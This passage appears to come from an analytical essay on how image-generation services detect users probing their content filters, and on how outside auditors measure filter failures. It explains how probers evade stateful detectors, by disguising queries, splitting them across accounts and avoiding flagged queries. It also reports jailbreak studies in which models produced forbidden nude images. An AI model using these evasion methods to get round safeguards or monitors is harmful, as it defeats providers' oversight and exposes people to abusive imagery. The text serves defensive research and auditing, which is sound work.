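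Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a separate history for each account. A neural network turns each picture into an embedding of 256 numbers. The researchers trained it to give a picture and a rotated or brightened copy similar embeddings, and to keep the embeddings of different pictures apart. For each new query x, the detector averages the distances to its 50 nearest neighbours in the account's history:

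D(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₅₀) / 50.

If D(x) is below the threshold, the provider closes the account. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures, sent in random order, would cause a false alarm.

They tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. One attack took an average of 14,720 queries to succeed and caused 288 alarms, so the attacker would have needed about that many accounts. Another took 325,200 queries and caused 6,377 alarms. Each new account starts with an empty history, and the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison, so it can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries. That limit works out to about 289 alarms for the first attack and 6,376 for the second, so the detector raised almost as many alarms as it could.

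Attackers who knew about the detector and disguised their queries did better. The most effective method succeeded in 76% of attempts and triggered 97 alarms on average. A version of the detector that compared pixels directly raised only 12 alarms against the same method, so the embedding provided most of the remaining protection.

The detector in *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020), also called Blacklight, instead compares each query with those from all accounts. It rounds a picture's colour values coarsely, so that tiny changes usually disappear, and arranges them in one row. It then converts every run of 20 neighbouring values into a code, using a secret function that outsiders cannot practically reverse. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values and therefore 3,072 − 20 + 1 = 3,053 runs.

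The 50 codes with the highest values become the picture's fingerprint. If more than 25 of them match those of any earlier picture, Blacklight rejects the query. Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so it replaces, on average, about 0.33 of the 50 codes in the fingerprint. An attacker who doesn't know the secret cannot predict which changes will alter the fingerprint.

| | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
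|---|---|---|
| History | One for each account | Shared by all accounts |
| Cause of an alarm | Small average distance to 50 earlier queries | More than 25 of 50 codes shared with one earlier query |
| Response | Close the account | Reject the query |
| Attack queries caught | 1.0% to 1.8% | 68.8% to 99.6% |
| Success of attackers who continued after alarms | 78% to 100% | 0% |

The last two rows come from Li and colleagues' own comparison, which used five attacks on CIFAR-10 and allowed up to 100,000 queries per attempt. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older detector, which can raise only one alarm per 51 queries and so could never have caught more than 2% of them. That detector relies on making the attacker pay for new accounts, whereas Blacklight is meant to make the queries themselves useless. The results still show that closing accounts offers little protection if new ones are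 cheap.

Neither detector needs to store the pictures or keep its history for long. Li and colleagues considered an attacker who stops after each rejection and waits for Blacklight to clear its history. If Blacklight cleared its history every 24 hours, the fastest of the five attacks would have taken an average of 1,092 days. A provider could therefore slow this kind of probing even with a retention period much shorter than Microsoft's 30 days.

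These results are now out of date. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) report in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that two newer adaptive attacks defeated Blacklight in 35% and 55% of attempts on larger photographs.

### From classifiers to image generators

Both detectors depend on honest customers seldom sending nearly identical queries, but customers of an image service often do. Someone who uploads a photograph and asks for ten different edits sends the same picture ten times, and a detector that looked only at the uploads would reject the last nine. Prompts from honest customers can be just as similar, for example when an illustrator revises a prompt or customers copy one from a website.

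Detecting similar prompts also requires a way to compare their meaning. Blacklight's fingerprints come from software that finds copied text, such as plagiarised code or spam. They could catch a prompt with one changed word but would miss the same request in entirely different words. An embedding can place paraphrases close together, but it may also place "a dog chasing a man" close to "a man chasing a dog", which describes a different picture. Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues both left other kinds of input to future research.

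Brown and colleagues built a detector for language models that looks for suspicious prompts instead of similar ones. It scores each of a user's prompts for harm and keeps the 30 highest-scoring ones. A language model then reads those 30 together and judges whether the user is pursuing a harmful aim. This makes it harder to hide harmful prompts among harmless ones. If 8 of a user's 400 prompts belong to a harmful project, the last 50 prompts contain one of them on average, but the 30 highest-scoring prompts could contain all 8.

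The researchers tested this on simulated users who asked questions about biology. They measured performance by the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The AUC rose from 0.76 for single prompts to 0.79 for users with a small model trained for the task, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger general model. Users who mixed in many harmless prompts could still greatly increase false alarms. An image service could use the same design, but it would have to score uploads and generated images as well as prompts.

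Chen and colleagues point out that their detector cannot catch an attacker who prepares a picture on a separate model and sends only the result.

### The price of a flagged query

Image services have another source of evidence, because a prober who is looking for a filter's boundary has to cross it repeatedly. Some of the queries will therefore be flagged queries, which the filter classifies as breaking the rules. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers should count these separately, since they can lead to restrictions or a closed account. They describe the cost of an attack as

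cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of all queries, including flagged ones, and c₀ is the basic cost of a query. Q_flagged is the number of flagged queries, and c_flagged is the additional cost of each.

The researchers ran existing attacks against a classifier of ordinary photographs, treating each picture's correct category as forbidden, and found that between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged. One attack used a median of 1,752 queries, of which 953 were flagged. If a provider closed each account after 20 flagged queries, this attack would need 48 accounts.

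Suppose each account costs the attacker $5 to set up and each query costs 2.5 cents. A flagged query then uses up a twentieth of an account, or 25 cents, and the attack costs

1,752 × $0.025 + 953 × $0.25 ≈ $282.

With free accounts it would cost about $44. The experiment used no content filter or image generator, so these totals only illustrate the model.

An attack with a higher share of flagged queries can still use up fewer accounts if it needs fewer queries overall. In another comparison by Debenedetti and colleagues, one attack needed 3,591 queries, 50% of which were flagged, and would have used up 90 accounts. Another had 74% of its queries flagged but needed only 328, so it would have used up 13 accounts.

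Probers can also reduce the number of flagged queries by sending requests they expect the filter to accept, though they then learn less from each answer. In the earlier example of a 2% refusal rate, an answer carried 0.14 bits on average, compared with 1 bit at a refusal rate of 50%. Collecting 1,000 bits would take at least 1,000 queries at the 50% rate, with 500 flagged, and about 7,070 at the 2% rate, with 141 flagged. A penalty for flagged queries therefore works better alongside a limit on all queries, because probers who avoid flags need more queries and are more likely to reach the limit.

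### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a service has a million users and one in 10,000 is a prober. A detector catches 99% of probers and wrongly accuses 1% of everyone else. It raises alarms for 99 of the 100 probers and for 9,999 of the 999,900 honest users. The share of correct alarms is

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%.

If the provider closed accounts automatically, it would ban about 100 honest users for every prober. If staff instead spent ten minutes checking each of the 10,098 alarms, the work would take about 1,700 hours. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

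Real detectors can be much less accurate than the one in this example. If the scores from Brown and colleagues' detector followed two normal curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.86, it would catch only about 21% of harmful users at a false alarm rate of 1%.

The error rate for single queries can also understate how often honest users are flagged. Chen and colleagues set their threshold to falsely flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures and noted that practical use might require a lower rate. If that rate applied independently to every query, someone who sent 1,000 unrelated pictures would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. If a provider closed flagged accounts, its most active honest customers would therefore be the most likely to lose theirs.

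The provider's response should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Li and colleagues chose to reject suspicious queries instead of banning the account, partly because a mistaken rejection does little harm. They also considered sending suspected attackers misleading answers. In an image service, an honest customer who triggered a false alarm might then pay for a bad picture without learning why. A ban is easier to justify after several independent signs of probing and a human review. If a second, independent test had the same error rates as the first, about half of the users who failed both would be probers. Two detectors that look for similar prompts would not provide this improvement, because they would make many of the same mistakes.

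### Harmless users who look like probers

Lee and colleagues tested how detectors handle harmless series of similar pictures, using 100 series of 50 successive stills from camera footage. At its default settings, Blacklight flagged all 100 series in one version of the test and 96 in the other. After the researchers adjusted its settings, it flagged none of them, but it caught only 53 of 100 attacks in the first version and 41 of 100 in the second.

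The researchers' own method first looks for similar pictures, then checks how the classifier's scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the scores tend to follow a pattern. The researchers expected the scores for harmless camera stills to vary without a pattern. A statistical test for such patterns caught all 100 attacks in both versions and flagged none of the harmless series.

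This is a clear improvement over Blacklight in the same test, but 100 harmless series are too few to measure the low false alarm rates that a large service needs. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate would raise no alarms in 100 harmless series about 37% of the time. Harmless footage could also produce a pattern, for example if a car slowly approached the camera.

The method would be harder to use with an image generator, because honest users also base new prompts on earlier results. An illustrator looks at each picture before changing the prompt. If the service refuses a harmless request, the user will probably reword it and try again, as a prober would. Counting refusals as well as similar prompts would not reliably distinguish honest users from probers.

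A looser threshold catches more probers but also more honest users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tried to calculate how far this trade-off limits detection. They assumed that the change from pictures to embeddings multiplies every distance by a factor between K_L and K_U. If M is the average distance between two ordinary pictures and F is the false alarm rate for such a pair, then

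detection rate ≤ P(size of alteration ≤ (K_U / K_L) · M / (1 − F)).

The right-hand side is the probability that the attacker's random alteration stays below a certain size. A lower false alarm rate reduces that size, which lowers the highest possible detection rate.

This limit matters little in practice for small alterations. If two ordinary pictures are 10 units apart on average, K_U is twice K_L, and F is 1%, the critical size is 20.2 units. The formula then rules out perfect detection only because some alterations might exceed that size, which is more than twice the average distance between unrelated pictures. Attackers normally make much smaller changes.

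Hooda and colleagues tested the detectors Blacklight and PIHA with up to a million pictures from each of two collections. As attackers made larger alterations, catching the same share of them required a higher false alarm rate. A prober can therefore become harder to detect by making larger changes, but these usually locate the boundary less precisely.

### Sharing a history between accounts

If a provider keeps a separate query history for each account, a prober can avoid detection by spreading queries across several accounts. Someone who divides 1,000 queries among 50 accounts sends only 20 from each, fewer than the 50 earlier queries that Chen and colleagues' detector needs. A shared history removes this advantage, but it also compares each honest user's queries with everyone else's, so two newspapers that edited the same agency photograph could set off an alarm.

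False matches become more common as the history grows, as they do with the stored fingerprints of generated pictures. Li and colleagues measured a false alarm rate below 0.1% on collections of 10,000 to 50,000 test pictures, so a large service could see a higher rate.

Like a shared cache, a shared history can reveal what other people have sent. Suppose a company uploads an unreleased advertisement, and a competitor who has obtained a copy uploads it too. If the service rejects the copy as a repeat but accepts comparable pictures, someone has probably sent nearly the same picture since the history was last cleared. Blacklight's one-way codes would make a stolen history hard to read, but they would not prevent this leak, because the competitor learns this from the rejection.

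The provider could respond normally and alert only its own staff. Outsiders would then learn nothing about other users from the response, but a prober would still get an answer to the query. Keeping a separate history for each organisation, as language model providers do with caches, would limit the leak but miss probers who use accounts in several organisations.

Brown and colleagues note that creating accounts and switching between them can itself produce unusual patterns that a provider could detect. They cite Anthropic's November 2025 report on an espionage campaign whose operators split their attacks into requests that each seemed plausible. Anthropic identified and banned the accounts involved, which shows that account-level measures can work against such a group, though it did not report how the activity was spread across accounts.

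### Rate limits and identity checks

A rate limit slows probing. Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 that one of Google's image classification services allowed 1,800 queries per minute. At that rate, the attack that took 14,720 queries would have needed about eight minutes. At 100 queries per day, it would have needed almost five months, or three days with 50 accounts. A search that needs only ten answers would still be possible under any limit that ordinary customers could accept.

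Rate limits also slow down honest customers with large jobs. A studio that needed 300 pictures within a day could not get them from an account limited to 100 per day. An app that serves thousands of people through one account would need a much higher limit.

The provider could limit refusals instead. With a limit of five per day, an attack with 953 flagged queries would take 191 days on one account. But OpenAI's March 2025 filters had a mistaken refusal rate of 5.9%. At that rate, an honest user who made 100 requests a day would expect about six refusals and would often reach the limit.

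Identity checks make new accounts more expensive and can prevent a banned user from returning under another name. In the example with 48 accounts, raising the price of an account from $1 to $50 would increase the attacker's account costs from $48 to $2,400. Brown and colleagues suggest that providers could use stronger identity or payment verification, perhaps building on the checks banks already have to make.

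With identity verification, honest users would have to give up some privacy, and those without the required documents or payment card could lose access. Verification also would not have identified the people behind Storm-2139, who used stolen keys. It is therefore easier to justify for high-volume access than for someone who wants to make a few pictures.

### How much a refusal should explain

A less detailed refusal gives a prober less information. In the earlier calculation, with 23 equally likely category codes and a 50% refusal rate, removing the codes reduced the average information per query from 3.3 bits to 1 bit. Someone who wanted to map all the categories might need more than three times as many queries. Someone who only wants to get one particular picture past the filter loses much less, because the service still shows whether each attempt succeeded.

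Vaguer refusals make it harder for honest users to correct a request. Suppose a prompt contains a celebrity's name, a brand, a weapon and a reference to an injury, and only one of them caused the refusal. A user who knew the category could change the right part immediately, but one who had to change one part at a time would need an average of 2.5 attempts, and up to four. The extra attempts would also look like boundary probing, so they could cause a stateful detector to raise more false alarms.

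Users also need an explanation to challenge a mistaken refusal. If the only message is that the request failed, they may not know whether they broke a rule, the filter made a mistake or the service had a technical fault. Researchers who study unequal treatment have the same problem.

Some explanations help honest users much more than they help probers. The provider can name the rule and say whether the prompt or the picture broke it, without revealing a score or the distance from the threshold. The text of the rule is usually public, so quoting it reveals little about how the filter works. Scores would help a prober much more, so a sensible default is to withhold them and give a broad category and a way to appeal.

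### Random decisions and delayed bans

If a filter deliberately gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, a prober would need at least 1.9 times as many queries to locate a fixed boundary. But it would also refuse 10% of the harmless requests it would otherwise have accepted, which is a poor trade-off.

Randomness does less harm inside the detector, where it doesn't affect which pictures the content filter accepts. Lee and colleagues randomly vary how their method rounds pixel values and which parts of a picture it compares, which makes it harder for an attacker to work out how large a change will avoid detection. This randomness can still cause the detector to miss a similar pair or raise a false alarm, so the provider has to measure the detector's error rates with the randomness included.

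Providers can delay a ban to hide which query led to it. Chen and colleagues point out that an immediate ban shows the attacker that the last query was too similar to earlier ones, which reveals information about the detector. They calculate that an attacker who chose queries carefully could learn about 5.6 bits from each banned account. Delaying individual refusals serves a different purpose, which is to hide the stage at which they occurred.

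Their alternative is to close accounts only at fixed points, such as when the total number of queries reaches the next power of two. With at most 2²⁰ queries per account, there are 21 such points, so the time of a ban reveals no more than log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits. However, an attacker may be able to send up to twice as many queries before losing the account, and so might need only half as many accounts.

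More frequent checkpoints reduce this advantage. If each checkpoint came after 10% more queries than the last, the best disguised attack would still need about 88 accounts instead of 97. The time of a ban could then reveal up to 6.7 bits. That figure is a maximum, while 5.6 bits is an average for one strategy, so comparing them does not show whether the delay makes the leak larger or smaller.

An honest user may find a ban harder to understand when it comes days after the request that caused the alarm. The provider can help by telling the user which rule was involved and keeping the relevant records until any appeal is over. But a delay gives staff time to correct a false alarm before the user loses access. For requests that could cause serious harm, the provider can block the picture immediately and postpone only the decision about the account.

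## What outside auditors can establish

Measures that slow people who probe a hosted image model also affect outside auditors. These researchers, journalists and security companies usually have the same black-box access as any customer, and their tests can look like an attack. They can often prove that a service made a picture its rules forbid, but establishing how often this happens is harder, and explaining why is harder still. Auditors disagree about how much of this work is their job.

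### The case for deeper access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make five arguments against relying on inputs and outputs alone.

There are so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter. Black-box tests have therefore missed failures that typical test questions do not expose, such as those caused by backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during training.

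Auditors also can't study a system's parts separately. Casper and colleagues give the example of input and output filters, both of which a hosted image service usually has. If a test prompt produces a harmless picture, an outsider may not know whether a filter would have caught a harmful one.

The third argument is that audit results depend on the auditor's choice of queries and can mislead. A system might pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A developer who knows the test can make the results more misleading by changing the system's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the flaw.

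Auditors with black-box access also can't reliably explain a model's outputs. They can change part of an input and see whether the output changes, but this often fails to identify the true cause. If they ask a language model to explain its decision, the explanation may not match the process that produced the decision.

Black-box results give developers little help in fixing a model's failures. The main remedy is to train the model on the examples it failed on, which may not fix the underlying problem.

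With white-box access, auditors can calculate which changes to an input would bring the system closer to failure, instead of finding them by trial and error. They can also look for evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a language model flatters conservative and liberal users differently. If no classifier could use the model's internal activity to tell the two groups apart, this would be stronger evidence of equal treatment than any number of even-handed answers. They acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

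"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to information about how a company built and uses a system, including training data, documentation, code and internal test results. For an image service, this could include the provider's record of which filter stopped each request.

Companies may object that auditors could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run calculations on a model's weights through an interface that prevents copying, or work in secure rooms on the company's premises. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors, who examine nuclear facilities on site. Financial auditors also work under confidentiality rules. The comparison is reasonable for on-site visits, but a remote interface is harder to secure because an auditor might be able to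 reconstruct the weights from enough intermediate results.

### O'Neil's reply

Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for companies and regulators, answered all five arguments on her blog, mathbabe, in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024).

She denies that auditors have to guess which inputs matter. Her company uses all the historical data it can get, so it examines how a system treated real people. She also thinks "understanding" an algorithm is impossible, even for the people who wrote it.

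O'Neil accepts that black-box auditors cannot separate a system's components and that they offer little help with repairs, but she sees neither as a flaw. In her view, an auditor decides whether something is going wrong, and an engineer finds out where. Combining the jobs would create a conflict of interest, because auditors paid for repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only those they could fix.

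She does not care how a system reasons if it consistently passes a well-designed series of discrimination tests. She agrees that black-box explanations are unreliable, but says that explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense and that auditors should test for harm instead.

O'Neil disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than the titles of their work suggest. O'Neil often works with records of real decisions, which companies provide or regulators require. Casper and colleagues would class much of this as outside-the-box access. They worry about audits without such records, such as an audit of an image service from an ordinary account, where the auditor must invent the requests.

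O'Neil's position is convincing when the goal is to find a harm, because one forbidden picture proves that the service can make it, whatever the mechanism. But Casper and colleagues are right that outputs are often not enough to explain a harm. A regulator may need an explanation to tell whether a fix removed the cause or only blocked the auditor's examples, even if providing one is not the auditor's job, as O'Neil could argue.

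The dispute matters most for estimating how often a harm occurs. Casper and colleagues write that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Random sampling provides one such assumption. If an auditor checked 3,000 requests drawn at random from a service's real traffic and found no failures, the upper end of the 95% interval for the failure rate would be

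1 − 0.025^(1/3000) ≈ 0.12%.

A failure rate of 0.12% in a random sample of requests would still mean about 12,000 failures a day on a service that handles ten million requests daily. The rate also wouldn't show how often a determined attacker would succeed, because an attacker doesn't choose requests at random. Only the provider can draw the sample, because outsiders do not see the traffic.

### White Circle's failure rates

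White Circle, an AI security company, tested whether several image services would produce nude images that their rules forbid. Its researchers' paper, *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, September 2026), reports results for DALL·E 3, GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. In October, the news site EURweb reported that two newer models had failed White Circle's tests more often than their predecessors.

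A test prompt counted as a success for the attacker if at least one of three pictures broke the rule. The share of pictures that broke the rule is therefore between a third of the reported rate, if each successful prompt produced one forbidden picture, and the full reported rate, if each produced three. The last column shows this range.

| Model | Prompts with at least one forbidden picture in three | Possible share of individual pictures |
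|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.5% | 3.2% to 9.5% |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 20.7% | 6.9% to 20.7% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 3.3% | 1.1% to 3.3% |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 7.8% | 2.6% to 7.8% |
| DALL·E 3 (now retired) | 13.3% | 4.4% to 13.3% |

The results establish that these services could produce forbidden pictures under attack, but not how often ordinary users receive them, because White Circle searched for prompts that would produce them. The rate for a single model also depended on how far the search had progressed. GPT-Image-2 produced forbidden pictures for 1.5% of prompts during the search and 3.3% after the researchers had settled on what worked best. A better search might have found a higher rate, so these figures are not an upper limit for attackers.

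For each older model, the final test used up to 1,500 pictures, or about 500 prompts. GPT-Image-2's rate of 3.3% corresponds to about 16 successful prompts and has a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 5%. If White Circle sent GPT-Image-2.5-Flare as many prompts, the interval for its 7.8% would be about 6% to 10%, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the increase. These intervals assume independent prompts, but White Circle's came from a few related approaches, so the true uncertainty is larger.

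### Who decides that a picture breaks the rules

A failure rate also depends on who or what grades the pictures. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that some of the automatic graders used in earlier studies were poor. On GPT-Image-2's pictures, the nudity detector NudeNet found only 24% of the violations that people had confirmed. InternVL2 found 95% of them, but about two thirds of the pictures it flagged were not violations.

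The choice of grader can change a study's conclusion. When Kharlapenko and colleagues reran one earlier method, its own grader counted 55 of 75 prompts as successful, while a grader they had calibrated against human judgments counted 5. Several methods with published success rates as high as about 30% fell to nearly zero under the stricter grading. They describe their reruns as best efforts, since some of the original methods relied on private data, so part of the drop may come from imperfect copies.

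White Circle graded the pictures with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general Google model given written criteria. On GPT-Image-2's pictures, 68% of the grader's flags were correct, and it found 71% of the violations. People then checked flagged pictures and removed false alarms. If they did not also check the unflagged pictures, the final rates are too low, probably more so for GPT-Image-2 than for Nano Banana 2, for which the grader found 91% of the violations.

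Members of the research team made the human judgments, labelling about 1,300 pictures. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity but only 0.24 to 0.38 for violence, self-injury, hate and suicide.

The published violation rates of 9.5% for Nano Banana 2 and 3.3% for GPT-Image-2 count only violations that people confirmed. The automatic grader had initially given 15.8% and 5.1%. The newer models' rates are 20.7% and 7.8%. EURweb writes that White Circle used criteria calibrated against human reviewers, which leaves open whether people also confirmed the newer models' violations. If they did, the rates more than doubled. If the newer rates are automatic scores, they are only about 31% and 54% higher than the older models' automatic scores.

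Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* also reports that both newer systems were clearly easier to defeat, but it relies on White Circle's tests, so it doesn't independently confirm the increase.

Models can rank differently on different kinds of harmful content, so a failure rate for nudity does not provide a general safety ranking. GPT-Image-2 did better than Nano Banana 2 on nudity but worse on hateful or dehumanising pictures, with an estimated failure rate of 31.0% against 21.3% for Nano Banana 2. Each of these two estimates is the rate of automatic flags multiplied by the share of flags that a person judged correct in a sample. Only one person labelled each sample, so the ranking for hate is less certain than the one for nudity.

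Agreed standards would make such results easier to compare. Kharlapenko said that safety tests of image generators still lack agreed minimum standards, according to Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026). *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) also describes evaluation as fragmented and applies the same procedure to seven models, including two image generators.

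Independent auditors can have incentives too. White Circle sells AI security, so it benefits when people worry about weak filters. O'Neil's warning about auditors who also do repairs applies here, although White Circle graded more strictly than earlier researchers, which counts in its favour. Its founder, Denis Shilov, told Ars Technica that AI laboratories test their own safety, publish their own results and set their own standards. He wants governments to require independent tests, which would also benefit companies like his.

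### Why the newer models failed more often

White Circle did not determine the cause. According to Watson, the company guesses that more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or that developers may have put new abilities ahead of safeguards.

A simple calculation shows why the rates alone cannot settle this. Suppose half of the test prompts pass the prompt check, 33% of those lead the model to draw a forbidden picture, and the image filter misses 20% of these pictures. The overall failure rate is then

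0.50 × 0.33 × 0.20 = 3.3%.

If the new model produced a forbidden picture for 78% of the prompts it received, and the filters stayed the same, the rate would rise to 7.8%. It would also reach 7.8% if the model stayed the same and the image filter missed 47% of forbidden pictures instead of 20%. The developer should look at the image model in the first case and the image filter in the second.

OpenAI writes that its Images 2.5 safeguards have the same foundations as those of Images 2.0, with additions for new risks. This fits either explanation, since a filter with unchanged accuracy would let more forbidden pictures through if the model drew more of them. Refusal codes that show which stage refused a request could help an auditor narrow down the possibilities, but OpenAI could answer the question directly by running the same prompts through each component and keeping the blocked pictures.

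OpenAI's published 1.09% failure rate for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst cannot settle the matter either, because OpenAI tested a different model on several kinds of content, using prompts it had chosen. Both that figure and White Circle's 7.8% for Flare could be accurate.

### Harmless requests that filters refuse

An audit that counts only forbidden pictures would give its best score to a service that refused every request. Auditors can avoid this by also sending requests that the service ought to accept. Users often complain about mistaken refusals. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one customer reports that the filter blocked a picture of a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle, and others say it blocked ordinary swimwear advertising. These complaints show that mistaken refusals happen, but auditors can't use them to estimate how often, because people rarely post about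 requests that succeed.

In the editing tests from *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Gemini refused 14.0% of harmless edits on sensitive themes and OpenAI's GPT system refused 11.5%. Alibaba's Qwen refused almost none, but it also accepted nearly all the edits with unsafe intent, most of which the other two refused. A useful audit therefore reports how often a service refuses harmless edits and how often it accepts unsafe ones, with both rates measured on the same version at the same setting.

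Auditors also have to decide what counts as a mistake. If a harmless swimwear advertisement breaks a cautious provider's rules, a filter that blocks it has applied the rules correctly, and the customer's disagreement is with the rules. OpenAI's figure of 5.9% for mistaken refusals by its March 2025 filters referred to requests that its own rules allowed. An outside study with its own definition of harmless could report a higher rate for the same filters without either figure being wrong.

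### Counting published pictures from Grok

Some auditors study pictures that users have already made instead of sending test requests. This is possible when a service publishes its results. On the social network X, for example, users could ask xAI's Grok for a picture by tagging the @Grok account in a public post, and the account would reply publicly.

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes two such counts. The European non-profit sampled 20,000 images that @Grok had generated, using data from 25 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. About half showed people in minimal clothing, mostly women. By 13 and 14 January, the share had fallen below 10%, which AI Forensics took as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards.

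These shares describe pictures that real users requested and received, unlike White Circle's rates. The first sample is large enough that, if it was random, the margin of error for a share of 50% would be about 0.7 percentage points. A larger sample would hardly improve the estimate, because the remaining uncertainty is about which pictures could enter the sample and how the researchers classified them.

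The category "minimal clothing" includes more than abuse. It could cover a holiday picture that the person shown had requested, as well as one that a stranger had made without permission. Auditors often cannot tell from the image alone whether the person agreed. To estimate how much abuse occurred, they would also need to examine the request, any original photograph and the relationship between the user and the person shown.

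The sample could not include pictures that people made privately. AI Forensics, working with WIRED, found that Grok's own website and app could produce far more explicit images than Grok on X. A fall in the public share therefore doesn't prove that people made fewer such pictures overall. Suppose users make 50,000 revealing pictures a day in public and 50,000 in private. If they start making 45,000 of the public ones in the private app instead, the public count falls by 90% while the total stays the same.

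The public share could also fall because users lose interest in a trend or request more pictures of other kinds. Running the same test requests before and after the drop would help distinguish these explanations from a new filter. If the service accepted the same requests both times, the drop probably came from a change in what users requested.

Later sharing is often private as well. Infobae describes a study of internet users in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom, released by Google in July 2026. It found that much of the nonconsensual sexual imagery made with AI is sent in direct messages or kept in private cloud storage. Even a thorough search of public websites would miss these pictures.

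According to IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes*, AI Forensics measured demand by putting non-working image-editing tools on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and recording what visitors asked for. In seven days it collected more than 1,000 prompts and uploaded pictures. Of the requests, 73% involved sexual content, and 83% of those, or about 61% of all requests, were attempts to undress or sexualise someone.

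This method captures requests that a filter would have blocked, which a sample of published pictures would miss. But the visitors had chosen an image-editing tool on a particular website, and may have included people whom stricter services had already turned away, so the 61% can't be applied to customers of ChatGPT or Gemini. Recording visitors' uploads without their knowledge also raises a privacy problem, especially if the pictures show other people.

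### When auditors get different answers from other users

An auditor testing a service from their own account has to assume that it treats them like any other user. A provider could recognise an auditor from the name on the account, a university's network address or a set of well-known test prompts, and then apply stricter filters. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, using software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

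A provider may treat an auditor differently without intending to. A system that detects probing may restrict an auditor who sends hundreds of similar prompts. Even one earlier refusal may affect later answers, as it seemed to in DeVilling's ChatGPT conversations. An approved researcher might have the opposite problem if the provider has loosened the filters on their account.

*Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2020) compares a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away for a discriminatory reason but blames the person's clothes. The service can give a false reason in the same way, because it controls both the decision and the explanation.

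Suppose a request has legitimate features L, such as the content of a prompt, and a hidden feature H, such as the customer's identity. The service decides with a rule f(L, H) but claims to use a rule g(L). A single refusal cannot expose the false claim, because the service can always invent a g that would have refused the same request. An auditor can expose it by sending two requests with the same L but different H. If the service accepts one and refuses the other, no fixed rule based only on L could have produced both decisions.

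An auditor can check whether a service treats auditors differently by having ordinary customers send the same prompts from their own accounts. All the accounts need the same settings and should start new conversations. Since many filters seem random, a single difference in results isn't enough to show different treatment. Suppose auditors' accounts receive 3 forbidden pictures in 500 tries, and customers' accounts receive 20 in 500. If the service treated both groups alike and the tries were independent, a difference at least this large would occur in only about one in 2,000 such comparisons.

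Auditors can also test with new prompts, because a provider can block old ones individually. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried two sets of 1,024 attack prompts that earlier researchers had published. None worked on GPT-Image-2, although White Circle's new prompts succeeded 3.3% of the time. OpenAI may have blocked the old prompts, or they may never have worked on its model. Either way, an auditor who used only those prompts would have given the model a perfect score. Auditors can reduce this problem by keeping some prompts unpublished until the test is over, though the provider will see them once the test begins and could block them before the next test.

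Audit results can also depend on the interface, so an auditor who tests only a model's consumer app may miss what the model does through its API. *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026), a press release from AI or Not, which sells software for detecting AI content, reports that two models refused certain requests in their consumer apps but fulfilled the same requests through their APIs. Its commercial source makes it weak evidence for exact rates, but others can easily check whether the apps and APIs differ.

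These checks cannot rule out all special treatment. A provider might recognise the volunteers, or change the filters after the audit. Access to the provider's records would help more. An inspector could pick ordinary requests at random from the logs, rerun them through the auditor's account, and confirm that both used the same model version and filter settings. This would require the outside-the-box access that Casper and colleagues recommend, and it would expose customers' prompts unless the provider first removed personal details.

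### Permission to test

An auditor may have no right to run these tests. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use barred customers from bypassing its safety measures, which an auditor may have to do to test whether a filter can be defeated. OpenAI can give selected testers permission, but auditors who need a company's approval may hesitate to publish results that embarrass it. The provider can also close an auditor's account before the test is complete.

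In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing. The promise would cover researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find.

Deciding who qualifies is the difficult part. If anyone could claim to be a researcher, the promise would also protect attackers, but if the company alone decided, it could exclude its critics. An independent body could reduce both risks by approving researchers or hearing appeals. Even so, a company's promise protects researchers only from that company. It cannot authorise a crime, and it does not bind a person whose photograph the researcher has used without consent.

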